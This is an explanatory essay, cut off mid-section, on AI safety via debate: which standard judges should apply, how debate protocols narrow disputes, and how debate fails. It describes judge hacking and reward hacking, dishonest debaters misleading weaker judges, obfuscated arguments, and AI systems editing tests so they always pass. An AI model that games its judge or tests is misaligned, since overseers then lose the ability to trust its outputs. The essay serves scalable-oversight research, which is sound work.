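# Soundness, cogency or acceptability: which standard should judges of AI debates apply?

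## What does the judge in an AI debate do, and why does its standard matter?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the score that training is meant to raise. The judge therefore needs some view of what makes an argument good. Logic and the study of everyday reasoning supply three main candidates (soundness, cogency and acceptability), and the same argument can meet one standard but fail another.

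### Why people may be unable to check the work

Developers of language models already rely heavily on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This works only to the extent that the raters can tell good output from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF will train models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

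Whether a person can judge an AI's work depends on the task. Irving and colleagues start with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy enough to assess. For example, someone who could never steer a strangely built robot through a backflip can still see whether it did one. For harder tasks, a person cannot assess the result even with an explanation, because the work is too complicated to follow or its flaw is too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person would then have to judge that criticism, which may also be flawed.

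*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent inside an AI company that does research tasks that would take a person one to three weeks and sends back something like a research paper. A reader may be unable to judge efficiently whether the work is good, or whether the agent's justification for it holds up. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to an AI system when the people giving it have limited skill and time.

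### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, both systems receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

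The debate never covers most of what bears on the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. It follows one line of objection and reply through a very large tree of possible arguments. The hope is that, with strong players on both sides, this line is good evidence about the rest of the tree, and mathematical results support this for idealised players and judges. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot evaluate a professional's opening move, but can count the score once two professionals have played the game out.

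With real judges, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose anything else. In the announcement that accompanied the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI compared the systems to expert witnesses before a jury. It also conceded that people might be poor judges, either too biased to decide well or not clever enough even after the debaters have narrowed the dispute to its simplest point.

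Later researchers have varied the format. Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions between rounds and choose when to stop. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), both sides write at the same time, so neither can answer the other within a round. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one system proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules only on the proposed answer. In all of these formats, the judge bases its decision on what two more capable or better-informed parties choose to tell it.

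To find out whether the opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one, so Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy. A single system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it, but nobody argues back. The consultant is randomly assigned the right or the wrong answer with equal probability. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert is alone with an expert who tries to mislead them half the time.

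*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) cautions that consultancy is a rather easy opponent for debate to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary model would not do. Elasky and colleagues prefer what they call open consultancy, where the consultant defends its own answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that, outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. That person's verdict is an oversight decision, such as whether to install a piece of code, and need not be used to train a model.

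### From verdict to reward

In training, the judge's verdict determines each debater's reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one language model play both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human raters of RLHF with an AI judge.) A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to repeat whatever had earned a high reward.

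Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters similarly. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. A judge who ended up 70% confident in one side would give that side about −0.51 and the other about −1.74. Under both rules for scoring debaters, the correct answer affects a debater's score only through its effect on the judge.

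A little arithmetic shows where this can go wrong. Suppose a system answers correctly with probability *p*, and the judge accepts correct answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The system's average reward is then the share of its answers that the judge accepts:

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose a system is right half the time (*p* = 0.5), and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers (*t* = 0.9) and 20% of its wrong ones (*f* = 0.2). If each accepted answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.55. If the system gets better at the task and *p* rises to 0.7, the average reward rises to 0.69. If it instead gets better at making wrong answers look right and *f* rises to 0.6, the average reward rises to 0.75, even though the system is right no more often than before. In a debate, the opponent's job is to keep *f* low by exposing wrong answers. But Liu, Rashkovan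 and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing what its designers intended. A familiar example is flattering the user. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the system wins the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) apply the term to human judges as well as AI ones, because people have prior beliefs, intuitions and biases that a capable system could learn to exploit.

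A judge can miss very ordinary errors. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) prints a model's solution to a school problem about three children's drawings. The model correctly finds that the children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A larger judge model, with no answer key, gave this solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1. Wang argues that a judge looking at a candidate answer scores its plausibility rather than its correctness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) makes a similar criticism of systems that train on their own verdicts.

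Elasky and colleagues argue that a judge does more harm by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. That seems correct for a system that answers alone, and for their own format, in which both sides can win or both can lose. It is less clearly correct when one side's loss is the other's gain, because a judge who rejects a right answer then also rewards the critic for a bad objection.

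### An argument about a patch

Suppose the question is whether a software patch, a change to an existing program, is correct, meaning that the program now does what it should on every input it may receive. The program works on lists, and an empty list is one of the inputs it may receive. The judge cannot read all the code. Debater A defends the patch:

1. All 400 tests pass.
2. A patch that passes its tests is correct.
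3. So this patch is correct.

Debater B replies that no test uses an empty list and that the patch probably crashes on one. The patch does crash, but the judge cannot tell this from the two speeches.

In logic, an argument consists of a conclusion and the premises its author gives for it. Here lines 1 and 2 are the premises, and line 3 is the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are all true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises and a false conclusion.

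Debater A argues that every patch that passes its tests is correct, that this patch passes its tests, and that it is therefore correct. The argument is valid, and the patch does pass all 400 tests. But the patch crashes on an empty list, so the conclusion is false, and the false premise must be that every patch that passes its tests is correct.

Debater B, by contrast, reaches the right answer through an invalid argument. B infers a crash from the fact that no test uses an empty list, but plenty of code handles cases that nobody tested. A judge who looked only at logical form would therefore prefer the debater with the wrong answer.

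Each of the three standards asks for something other than bare validity:

- **Soundness** requires that an argument be valid and that every one of its premises be true.
- **Cogency** requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it.
- **Acceptability** requires premises, or a whole argument, that a reasonable judge should accept or that survive objection.

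Debater A's argument is unsound, whatever the judge thinks of it. Its cogency and acceptability take longer to work out, because both depend on what it is reasonable to believe about tests and code one has not read.

### Persuading and justifying

An argument persuades when it leads its audience to believe the conclusion. It justifies the conclusion when its premises give good reason to believe it, whether or not the audience does. If the judge in the example sides with Debater A, then A's argument has persuaded the judge. That verdict does not settle whether 400 passing tests are good enough reason to call the patch correct once someone has pointed out that none of them covers an empty list, because the answer depends on the tests and the patch.

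Persuasion has a great practical advantage for training because anyone can measure it without knowing the right answer. Khan and colleagues count one debater as more persuasive than another if it wins more than half of the matches between them, averaged over both ways of assigning the sides. This measure needs only a judge and a set of questions. Justification cannot be measured by a similar count, because somebody has to examine the reasons and work out what they support.

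If judges were persuaded only by arguments that justify their conclusions, rewarding debaters for persuading would also reward them for justifying, and the difference between the two would be of only philosophical interest. The case for debate requires only that persuasion and justification go together most of the time. Buhl and colleagues list this among the assumptions of their safety argument, which requires the human input to reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that judges will face.

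If an argument can persuade the judge without justifying its conclusion, training makes such arguments more likely. When the judge accepts Debater A's argument, the system that wrote it becomes a little more likely to argue this way again and to produce patches that suit the argument, which need only pass the existing tests. The reward doesn't distinguish these patches from correct ones. The 400 tests have the same weakness as the judge. Liu and colleagues note that an incomplete automatic check can accept work that fails at the intended task, and they see debate as a possible remedy because an opponent can produce the case the check left out. Debater B did roughly that, but offered only a "probably" when demonstrating a crash would have been better.

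Telling the judge to side with whoever finds a gap in the tests would not fix this. Suppose the next patch also lacks a test for empty lists but handles them correctly. Debater B can repeat the same objection, and this time B is wrong. If the judge rewards the objection both times, B learns to raise it against every patch.

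## What are judges told to score, the answer or the arguments?

Before a judge can apply a standard for good arguments, someone has to decide whether the judge should score the arguments or the answer. The judge can read the debate and pick the answer it thinks is right, in which case the arguments matter only if they change its mind. Or it can grade the arguments and give the win to whoever argued better.

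In the software patch example, these two instructions can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the judge knows that most patches that pass 400 tests are correct, and Debater B points out that no test uses an empty list. The judge may still think the patch is probably correct, but also that B made a better point than anything A said. The judge would then side with A if told to score the answer, and with B if told to score the arguments. The verdict for B is right if the patch crashes on an empty list, and the verdict for A is right if it doesn't.

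### The 2018 instruction

Irving and colleagues proposed giving the judge a written instruction on what to score. Their sample reads: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Under this wording the judge rewards a statement, so a debater defending the wrong answer could in principle win by making the most useful true statement.

They also suggest that the judge reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to answer, as long as the debater can defend that admission against its opponent. Without that condition, debaters could plead ignorance every time and the method would be useless. They would also have the judge punish a debater whose opponent exposes a misleading statement, even if that leaves the original question open.

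Finally, a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win. This keeps debates short, because both sides can go straight to the point most in dispute. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still want to side with Bob. The rule also works badly for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. For these, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if that confidence was overstated.

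The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" scored answers alone. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels, picked the more likely of the two digits as the winner. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games, but only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and could win with any wrong one. Scoring answers was easy here because the judge had already learned to recognise digits from examples, and neither program could lie about a pixel. A judge who reads a debate in words may have neither advantage.

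### Rewarding debaters who are not yet good

In online discussion of the proposal, a critic argued that an instruction to the judge must make honesty the best strategy for debaters who play perfectly, and must also reward improvement while debaters are still weak, as they are when training starts. The critic objected that nobody had shown an instruction that does both.

The critic's example was a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. Ideally, a debater states the total and the totals of the two halves, its opponent picks the half that is wrong, and they continue until the judge has a single sum to check. The trouble is finding an instruction under which debaters would learn to do this:

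- **Pick the likelier answer.** Early in training both debaters make many mistakes, so catching one of them in a wrong subtotal says little about whose total is right, and the judge has little reason to reward the catch. Late in training the first speaker is nearly always right, so the judge believes the first speaker and discounts any criticism. The first speaker then has little to fear from lying.
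- **Treat every unanswered statement as true.** The debater who speaks last wins.
- **Punish the first falsehood the judge can detect.** A debater does best to state a total and refuse to explain it, because every further number is another chance to get caught.

Irving and colleagues concede that how debaters behave near optimal play depends critically on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with an exposed flaw. They call their hope that near-optimal debaters will be honest "far from a solid argument".

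### Choosing the better claim

*Writeup* describes trials that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

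Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of its case. So Barnes and colleagues narrowed what the judge decides. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims, and the opponent may object to any of them. If a debater contests an objection, the next round is about that objection alone. In the last round, the judge decides whether adding an objection to a claim makes the claim "more accurate and helpful", and that verdict settles the whole debate.

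In their worked example, the dishonest debater says that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, and the honest one says eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, and then to those between 5 and 10. The judge only has to see that 7 is the one prime in that range.

Barnes and colleagues preferred asking judges which claim is better to asking them to weigh the overall strength of two arguments. They thought weighing arguments was much harder than spotting a lie and less likely to work in fields the judge does not understand. Asking which claim is better also allows for imperfect statements. An honest debater limited to 250 characters will say ambiguous things too, so the judge cannot simply rule against whoever is ambiguous.

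The critic's worry about early training remained after the trials. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so convincing evidence of a lie decides the debate. They acknowledge that this may not reliably reward a debater for becoming less dishonest, which could make honest strategies hard to learn. They also told judges to treat an uncontested objection as probably valid, but were "pretty sure" that this was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, and its opponent may concede the objection for tactical reasons.

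Under this rule, Debater B could still win against a good patch, because pointing out that "no test uses an empty list" makes A's claim more accurate and helpful whether or not the patch is good. If B instead claims that the patch crashes, A can dispute that, and the next round is about what the program does when given an empty list.

### Marking schemes in recent systems

When the judge is a language model, some researchers put a marking scheme for arguments into its prompt. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had two models that could see an image argue about it before a judge that could not. In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes speeches for competitive debates. One of its components grades past speeches so that the system can draw on the good ones. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli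 and Kent (2026) had models debate questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged policy debates to measure how confident models are that they will win.

| Subject of the debates | What the judge grades | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Relevance, acceptability and credibility of each premise, from 1 to 3, and consistency with the debater's own description of the image | An answer |
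| Competitive debate motions | Acceptability, inference and defeasibility, relevance, robustness and rhetorical clarity, from poor to excellent | A grade for each type of argument used |
| Questions with no agreed answer | Logic and ethics of each challenge and each reply, from 0 to 1 | Challenge valid, reply valid or unresolved |
| Policy motions | Direct engagement with the opponent, evidence, logical validity, response to every argument, comparison of impacts | A winning side |

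Only the judge in the image debates has to name an answer that could be right or wrong. Its prompt defines an acceptable premise as one "worthy of being believed" and leaves the judge to decide this by "common sense". A judge that cannot see the picture will therefore tend to give higher scores to premises that describe something usual. A debater who truthfully reports a snowman on a beach could score lower than one who falsely reports a sandcastle.

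The judge also rates a premise as more credible if it gives "as much detail of the topic of the debate" as possible. But a debater can easily invent detail when the judge cannot see what is being described. The check against the debater's own description should catch a careless liar, but not one who makes up a scene and sticks to it. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a made-up description can mislead the judge. Prasad and Nguyen's criteria favour specific, verifiable evidence. Specific evidence is as easy to invent as detail, but someone can at least check evidence that is verifiable.

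Adhikari and Lapata list sufficient support for the conclusion among their criteria, but the judge's prompt includes no score for it. In a sample judgment they print, the question was whether an image contained fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counted two gray cars and one minivan, and concluded that there were fewer cars. The judge gave these premises 3 for relevance, 2 for acceptability and 1 for credibility, and questioned whether a tandem bicycle counts as a car. It ruled against this debater because of the low marks for the premises, and never mentioned that they contradicted the conclusion.

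Even so, the debates improved accuracy. The weakest of the four models was right 30.7% of the time on its own on questions where it disagreed with another model. On those questions, the judge was right 46.5% of the time after consultancy with that model and 59.3% after debate. The marking scheme probably doesn't explain most of the gain over consultancy, because the instructions for the two were similar. The presence of an opponent is a likelier explanation. In consultancy, most of the models persuaded the judge much more often than they were right, whereas in debate their win rates roughly followed their accuracy.

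Li and colleagues demand more of the reasoning. An inference is defeasible if it normally holds but further facts could defeat it, and their grader marks down speakers who treat such an inference as certain. In one of the prompt's bad examples, a speaker who saw two sick people near a factory blames the factory for every illness in the region. In a good example, the speaker argues for stricter regulation because decades of industrial pollution caused disease in nearby towns. This argument is rated "good" for acceptability although the speaker cites no evidence that the pollution caused the disease. The grades correlate at about 0.64 with those of human experts, which is fair agreement about how well people argued but does not show that the better-graded arguments had true conclusions. The last criterion combines resistance to objections with clarity of delivery, so a polished speaker can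 gain marks that should require a sturdier argument.

### When the marking scheme decides the winner

Giovannelli and Kent made the standard adjustable. Their judge can score logic by strict deduction, by weighing probabilities, or by informal criteria such as relevance and sufficient evidence, among other options. Debater A's valid argument should do well under strict deduction despite its false premise. The more honest argument, "400 tests pass, so the patch is probably correct", should do badly under that standard because its conclusion does not follow with certainty.

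The judge can also score ethics, and the user decides how much each score counts. Giovannelli and Kent tested this by running ten debates on free will under each setting, between one debater who trusted only observable evidence and another who also accepted faith and revelation. The first debater did better when the judge scored logic alone, or logic and duty-based ethics together. The second did better when the judge scored ethics alone, although the arguments were similar. Because there is no agreed answer on free will, nobody can say which of these results was wrong.

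Besides the judge's scores, each claim in their system has a strength from 0 to 1, which the debater assigns and must lower somewhere when the judge upholds a criticism. The debater tries to maximise the strength of its overall position, which by default is

*average strength of its claims* × *n* / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of claims. A position that rests on one claim of strength 1, which their scale describes as beyond reasonable dispute, scores 0.5. A position with nine claims of strength 0.6 scores 0.54. If the position needed all nine to be true, and they were independent, the chance of that would be about 1%. The formula makes sense for separate lines of support, but it rewards a debater for adding mediocre claims to a conclusive one.

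The strengths that debaters assign to their own arguments also need an outside check. In the debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran between different models, average confidence in winning rose from 73% at the start to 83% by the last round, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides ended at least 75% sure of winning. Irving and colleagues' remedy for weak evidence is to have debaters state their confidence in each point. Prasad and Nguyen's figures cover whole debates and not single points, but they suggest that this remedy would need debaters who judge their own case better.

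Prasad and Nguyen's judges also kept track of dropped arguments, which are the ones a debater failed to answer. Competitive debating has the same rule, and Irving and colleagues deliberately reversed it. If unanswered arguments count against a debater, debaters gain by making more claims than their opponents have room to answer. A debater who spends the whole reply on the one decisive error then risks losing for ignoring the rest. The rule is reasonable for a policy motion, where several independent considerations may each count for something, but it works poorly where a single counterexample settles the question, as it does for the patch.

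### What each choice costs

In the training study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge rules on the final answer. A judge who scores answers is aiming at what the overseers want to know, and researchers can test it on questions whose answers they already have. But a judge who cannot follow the dispute has to solve the problem alone or fall back on what it believed beforehand. With two possible answers, it will still be right about half the time by guessing, and the training then rewards whatever the lucky side said.

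Michael and colleagues soften this by having judges report probabilities, so a judge who has learned nothing useful can stay near 50%. Debate can then help with oversight even if it leaves some questions open, as long as judges are not confidently wrong in ways a debater can exploit. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side has given positive proof of its position. That would protect against persuasive guesswork but give up part of the power that Irving and colleagues hoped debate would have.

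Scoring arguments gives the judge smaller tasks. It can check whether a quotation supports a claim, or whether two statements contradict each other, without knowing the answer to the main question. It can also reward a debater for exposing a bad step long before either side can reliably find the truth, which the critic found that a judge who simply picks the likelier answer doesn't do. However, a false answer can score well if its premises are plausible and consistent, and a true answer can lose because its defender argued badly.

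Asking the judge to score both the answer and the arguments, as Adhikari and Lapata do, does not by itself avoid the problem. Their judge first discards every premise that scores below 3 on relevance, acceptability or credibility, then chooses an answer using the premises that remain, so it may discard a true but surprising premise before it considers the answer. It would be safer to let the judge use these scores to find weak points and ask about them, and to base the debaters' reward on the answer. The exception is when a debater catches its opponent in a deliberate deception. Irving and colleagues' rule is to punish the deceiver even when the question remains open. This seems right, because a reward based only on the answer would leave the deception unpunished whenever the deceiver was on the correct side.

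## Can a judge weaker than the debaters check that an argument is sound?

A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion must be true. A judge who accepted only sound arguments would therefore never accept a wrong answer. Neither cogency nor acceptability guarantees this. But to apply the soundness standard, the judge has to know that the premises are true, and AI debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters.

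Finding out that an argument is unsound can be much easier than confirming that it is sound. Debater A's argument about the patch relies on the premise that every patch that passes its tests is correct. The judge can reject this premise without reading the code, because one earlier patch that passed its tests and then failed refutes it. But an unsound argument may still have a true conclusion, so the judge has learned that A did not prove the patch correct but still does not know whether it crashes.

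### Unstated premises

People seldom state every premise they rely on. Suppose A says only, "All 400 tests pass, so this patch is correct." The stated premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. If the judge adds the premise A seems to be assuming, that a patch that passes its tests is correct, the argument becomes valid but the added premise is false. The argument is unsound on both readings, but one judge will call A's mistake a bad inference and another will call it a false premise.

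Debater B's reply works the same way. "No test uses an empty list, so the patch crashes on one" has a true premise but is invalid. Adding the premise that programs crash on every input their tests leave out makes it valid, but that premise is false.

Debaters can exploit this. If they learn that a judge mainly checks whether conclusions follow, they can add whatever sweeping premise makes the step valid, and if the judge mainly checks whether the stated facts are true, they can leave that premise out. It therefore helps if the opponent can make a debater state the missing premise, because the opponent then has a definite claim to attack.

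A judge who fills in premises too generously has a different problem. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". In elementary logic, an if-then statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. So take B's argument in this form:

1. No test uses an empty list.
2. If no test uses an empty list, the patch crashes on one.
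3. So the patch crashes on an empty list.

The patch does crash, so line 2 counts as true and the argument is sound. The next patch also lacks a test for empty lists but handles them correctly, so line 2 is false and the same argument is unsound. B had equally weak evidence both times. With the premise filled in this way, soundness depends on whether B was right, not on whether B had a good reason.

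### Why soundness is hard to use as a standard

Even an argument of the form "P, therefore P" is valid, because its conclusion cannot be false if its premise is true, and it is sound whenever P is true. If debater A says that the patch is correct because it is correct, and debater B says that it crashes because it crashes, one of them has given a sound argument, but the judge cannot tell which from the arguments alone. Informal logicians call this fault begging the question, but the definition of soundness does not exclude it.

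Most arguments about the world also aren't deductive. Suppose a debater argues that a patch is probably correct because 400 tests pass. A judge who insists on soundness must either reject this argument or have the debater make it valid, usually by adding a false generalisation. Either way, the judge penalises a debater who made a modest claim on fair evidence.

To see that an argument is sound, the judge must know that each premise is true, and a judge with that knowledge could often work out the answer alone. Even a premise like "all 400 tests pass" may need checking. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that in badly configured training environments for software engineering, AI systems often cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

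This last difficulty is less serious when each premise is easier to check than the conclusion. Nobody can see at a glance how many primes are below a million, but anyone with a calculator can check whether a particular small number is prime. The remaining problem is the number of checks. Theorists of debate have tried to reduce it by having the opponent choose what the judge checks. These theorists use "soundness" to mean a different property.

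### Sound arguments and sound protocols

A debate protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, what they may say and how the judge decides. The theory of interactive proofs studies how a limited checker can verify the claims of a more powerful party it does not trust. In this theory, a protocol is sound if a dishonest party can rarely get a false claim accepted, and complete if an honest party can get a true claim accepted. A protocol needs both properties. If the judge rejected every patch, the protocol would be sound, but good patches would never be accepted.

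A debate protocol can be sound even if the judge never establishes that any particular argument is sound. An argument's soundness concerns one set of premises and one conclusion, whereas a protocol is sound if false claims usually lose, whatever a dishonest debater tries.

### Checking one step of a long argument

Irving and colleagues produced the earliest result of this kind. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is a common rough definition of a feasible computation. They then considered what this judge could decide with different kinds of help.

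Without help, it can decide the problems in the class P, which are those it can solve for itself. If one AI system proposes a solution for it to check, it can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to mark. With two opposing debaters, it can go further. Write *H* for the judge, *x* for Alice's statements and *y* for Bob's. Alice can win a three-turn debate about question *q* if

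∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ : *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂) = 1

In words, Alice can open with a statement that lets her answer any reply from Bob in a way that makes the judge say yes. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by the debaters leads to the right answer.

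A judge weaker than the debaters can check an argument if the debaters narrow their dispute to a point the judge can settle. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the primes up to 20, but the same method works on a much larger scale. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 1,048,576, which is 2 to the power of 20. She splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, Bob says which count is wrong, and they repeat this with the half he picks. After 20 splits, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

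The full argument for Alice's total has more than a million premises, one for each number. The judge checks one premise and some simple sums. If Bob always picks a half that is wrong, a false total will lose. Irving and colleagues show that the same halving works for a long simulation, such as one in physics. Alice gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. The simulation must have no randomness.

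Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or single binary digits, that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of *s* gates, each of which performs one simple logical operation, can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs. The total is at most

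log₂ *s* + 3

For a circuit of a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits. They also prove that if an answer depends on all *n* bits of a question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most a few bits. For every problem that an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows no faster than in proportion to log *n*.

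Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That seems a little too optimistic, because 20 is roughly their lower bound, and the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that does the checking. If that circuit had *n*³ gates for an *n*-bit input, the upper bound would be about 63 queries. That is still very few, but a bit in a formal record is much easier to judge than an English sentence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as few queries, and what happens when the judge is a language model whose inner workings the debaters cannot exploit.

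These results also assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob must always know which half of the range or which gate is wrong. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies, and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### When the debaters have limits too

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) presents a method for debaters with limited computing power. It is doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can do their part with a feasible amount of work. The method suits questions that a person could in principle answer by following a long but feasible procedure. One debater, Alice, carries out the procedure and records each step, including what she expects a person to say wherever it calls for human judgment. The other, Bob, goes through the same steps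 and points to one that is wrong, so a person needs to judge only that step.

Bob can find the error here because he can repeat the whole procedure, but often that would take too much work. Suppose each claim rests on 99 smaller claims, each of those on another 99, and so on. Three levels down there are 970,299 claims to check, and five levels down there are about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would still need only one human judgment here, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree of claims.

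Some of what an AI system does may not break down into steps a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers the strongest version of this worry with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI system's work are both computations, so a version of that work in human-sized steps should be only polynomially longer. But that can still be far too long. If the number of steps is squared, for example, a million steps for the AI system become a trillion in the human version.

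Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described a problem called an obfuscated argument, which remains even when every step is easy to judge. It is a long false argument in which each step looks plausible and neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare it to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs but not know where, and the person who wrote it may not know either.

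Factoring large numbers gives a clearer example, in which a number *N* is the product of two enormous primes that neither debater can find. Alice claims that *N* has no factor between 2 and its square root, which would make it prime. Bob knows this is false, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice then splits the range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob does not know which, so he has to guess. If he picks the wrong half, everything Alice says from then on is true and she wins. For a 2,048-bit number there are about 1,024 such splits, so Bob has almost no chance of guessing right every time.

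Bob would do better to explain the test to the judge. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes contrasts the factoring case with an argument about a primality test, where the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them tell quickly whether a proposed step is right. Barnes would like a protocol that distinguishes arguments whose flaws, if any, the debaters could easily find from arguments whose flaws they could not. The judge would then trust only arguments of the first kind.

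A judge who sees one step at a time has little protection against obfuscation, because plausible steps do not add up to a plausible conclusion. If an argument needs *n* steps, each is independently 99% likely to be right, and the argument fails if any one of them is wrong, then the chance that all of them hold is 0.99ⁿ:

| Steps | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

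For 100 independent steps to all hold with a probability of 0.9, each would have to be about 99.9% likely. If each step is 99% likely but the steps are not independent, the probability that all 100 hold could be as low as zero, if their errors never coincide, or as high as 0.99, if they all hold or all fail together. If only one of the 100 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, the judge would have to check 50 of them to have an even chance of finding it.

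The judge could refuse to accept any argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes agrees that this would keep false claims out, but says the original problem was how to do so without also rejecting long, honest arguments. This rule makes it easy for a protocol to be sound (reject false claims) but hard for it to also be complete (accept true ones).

### Letting the opponent be unsure

In the factoring example, Bob knows that Alice is wrong but has to stake everything on guesses about where. Brown-Cohen and Irving's prover-estimator debate lets him express his uncertainty instead. Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, repeat four steps:

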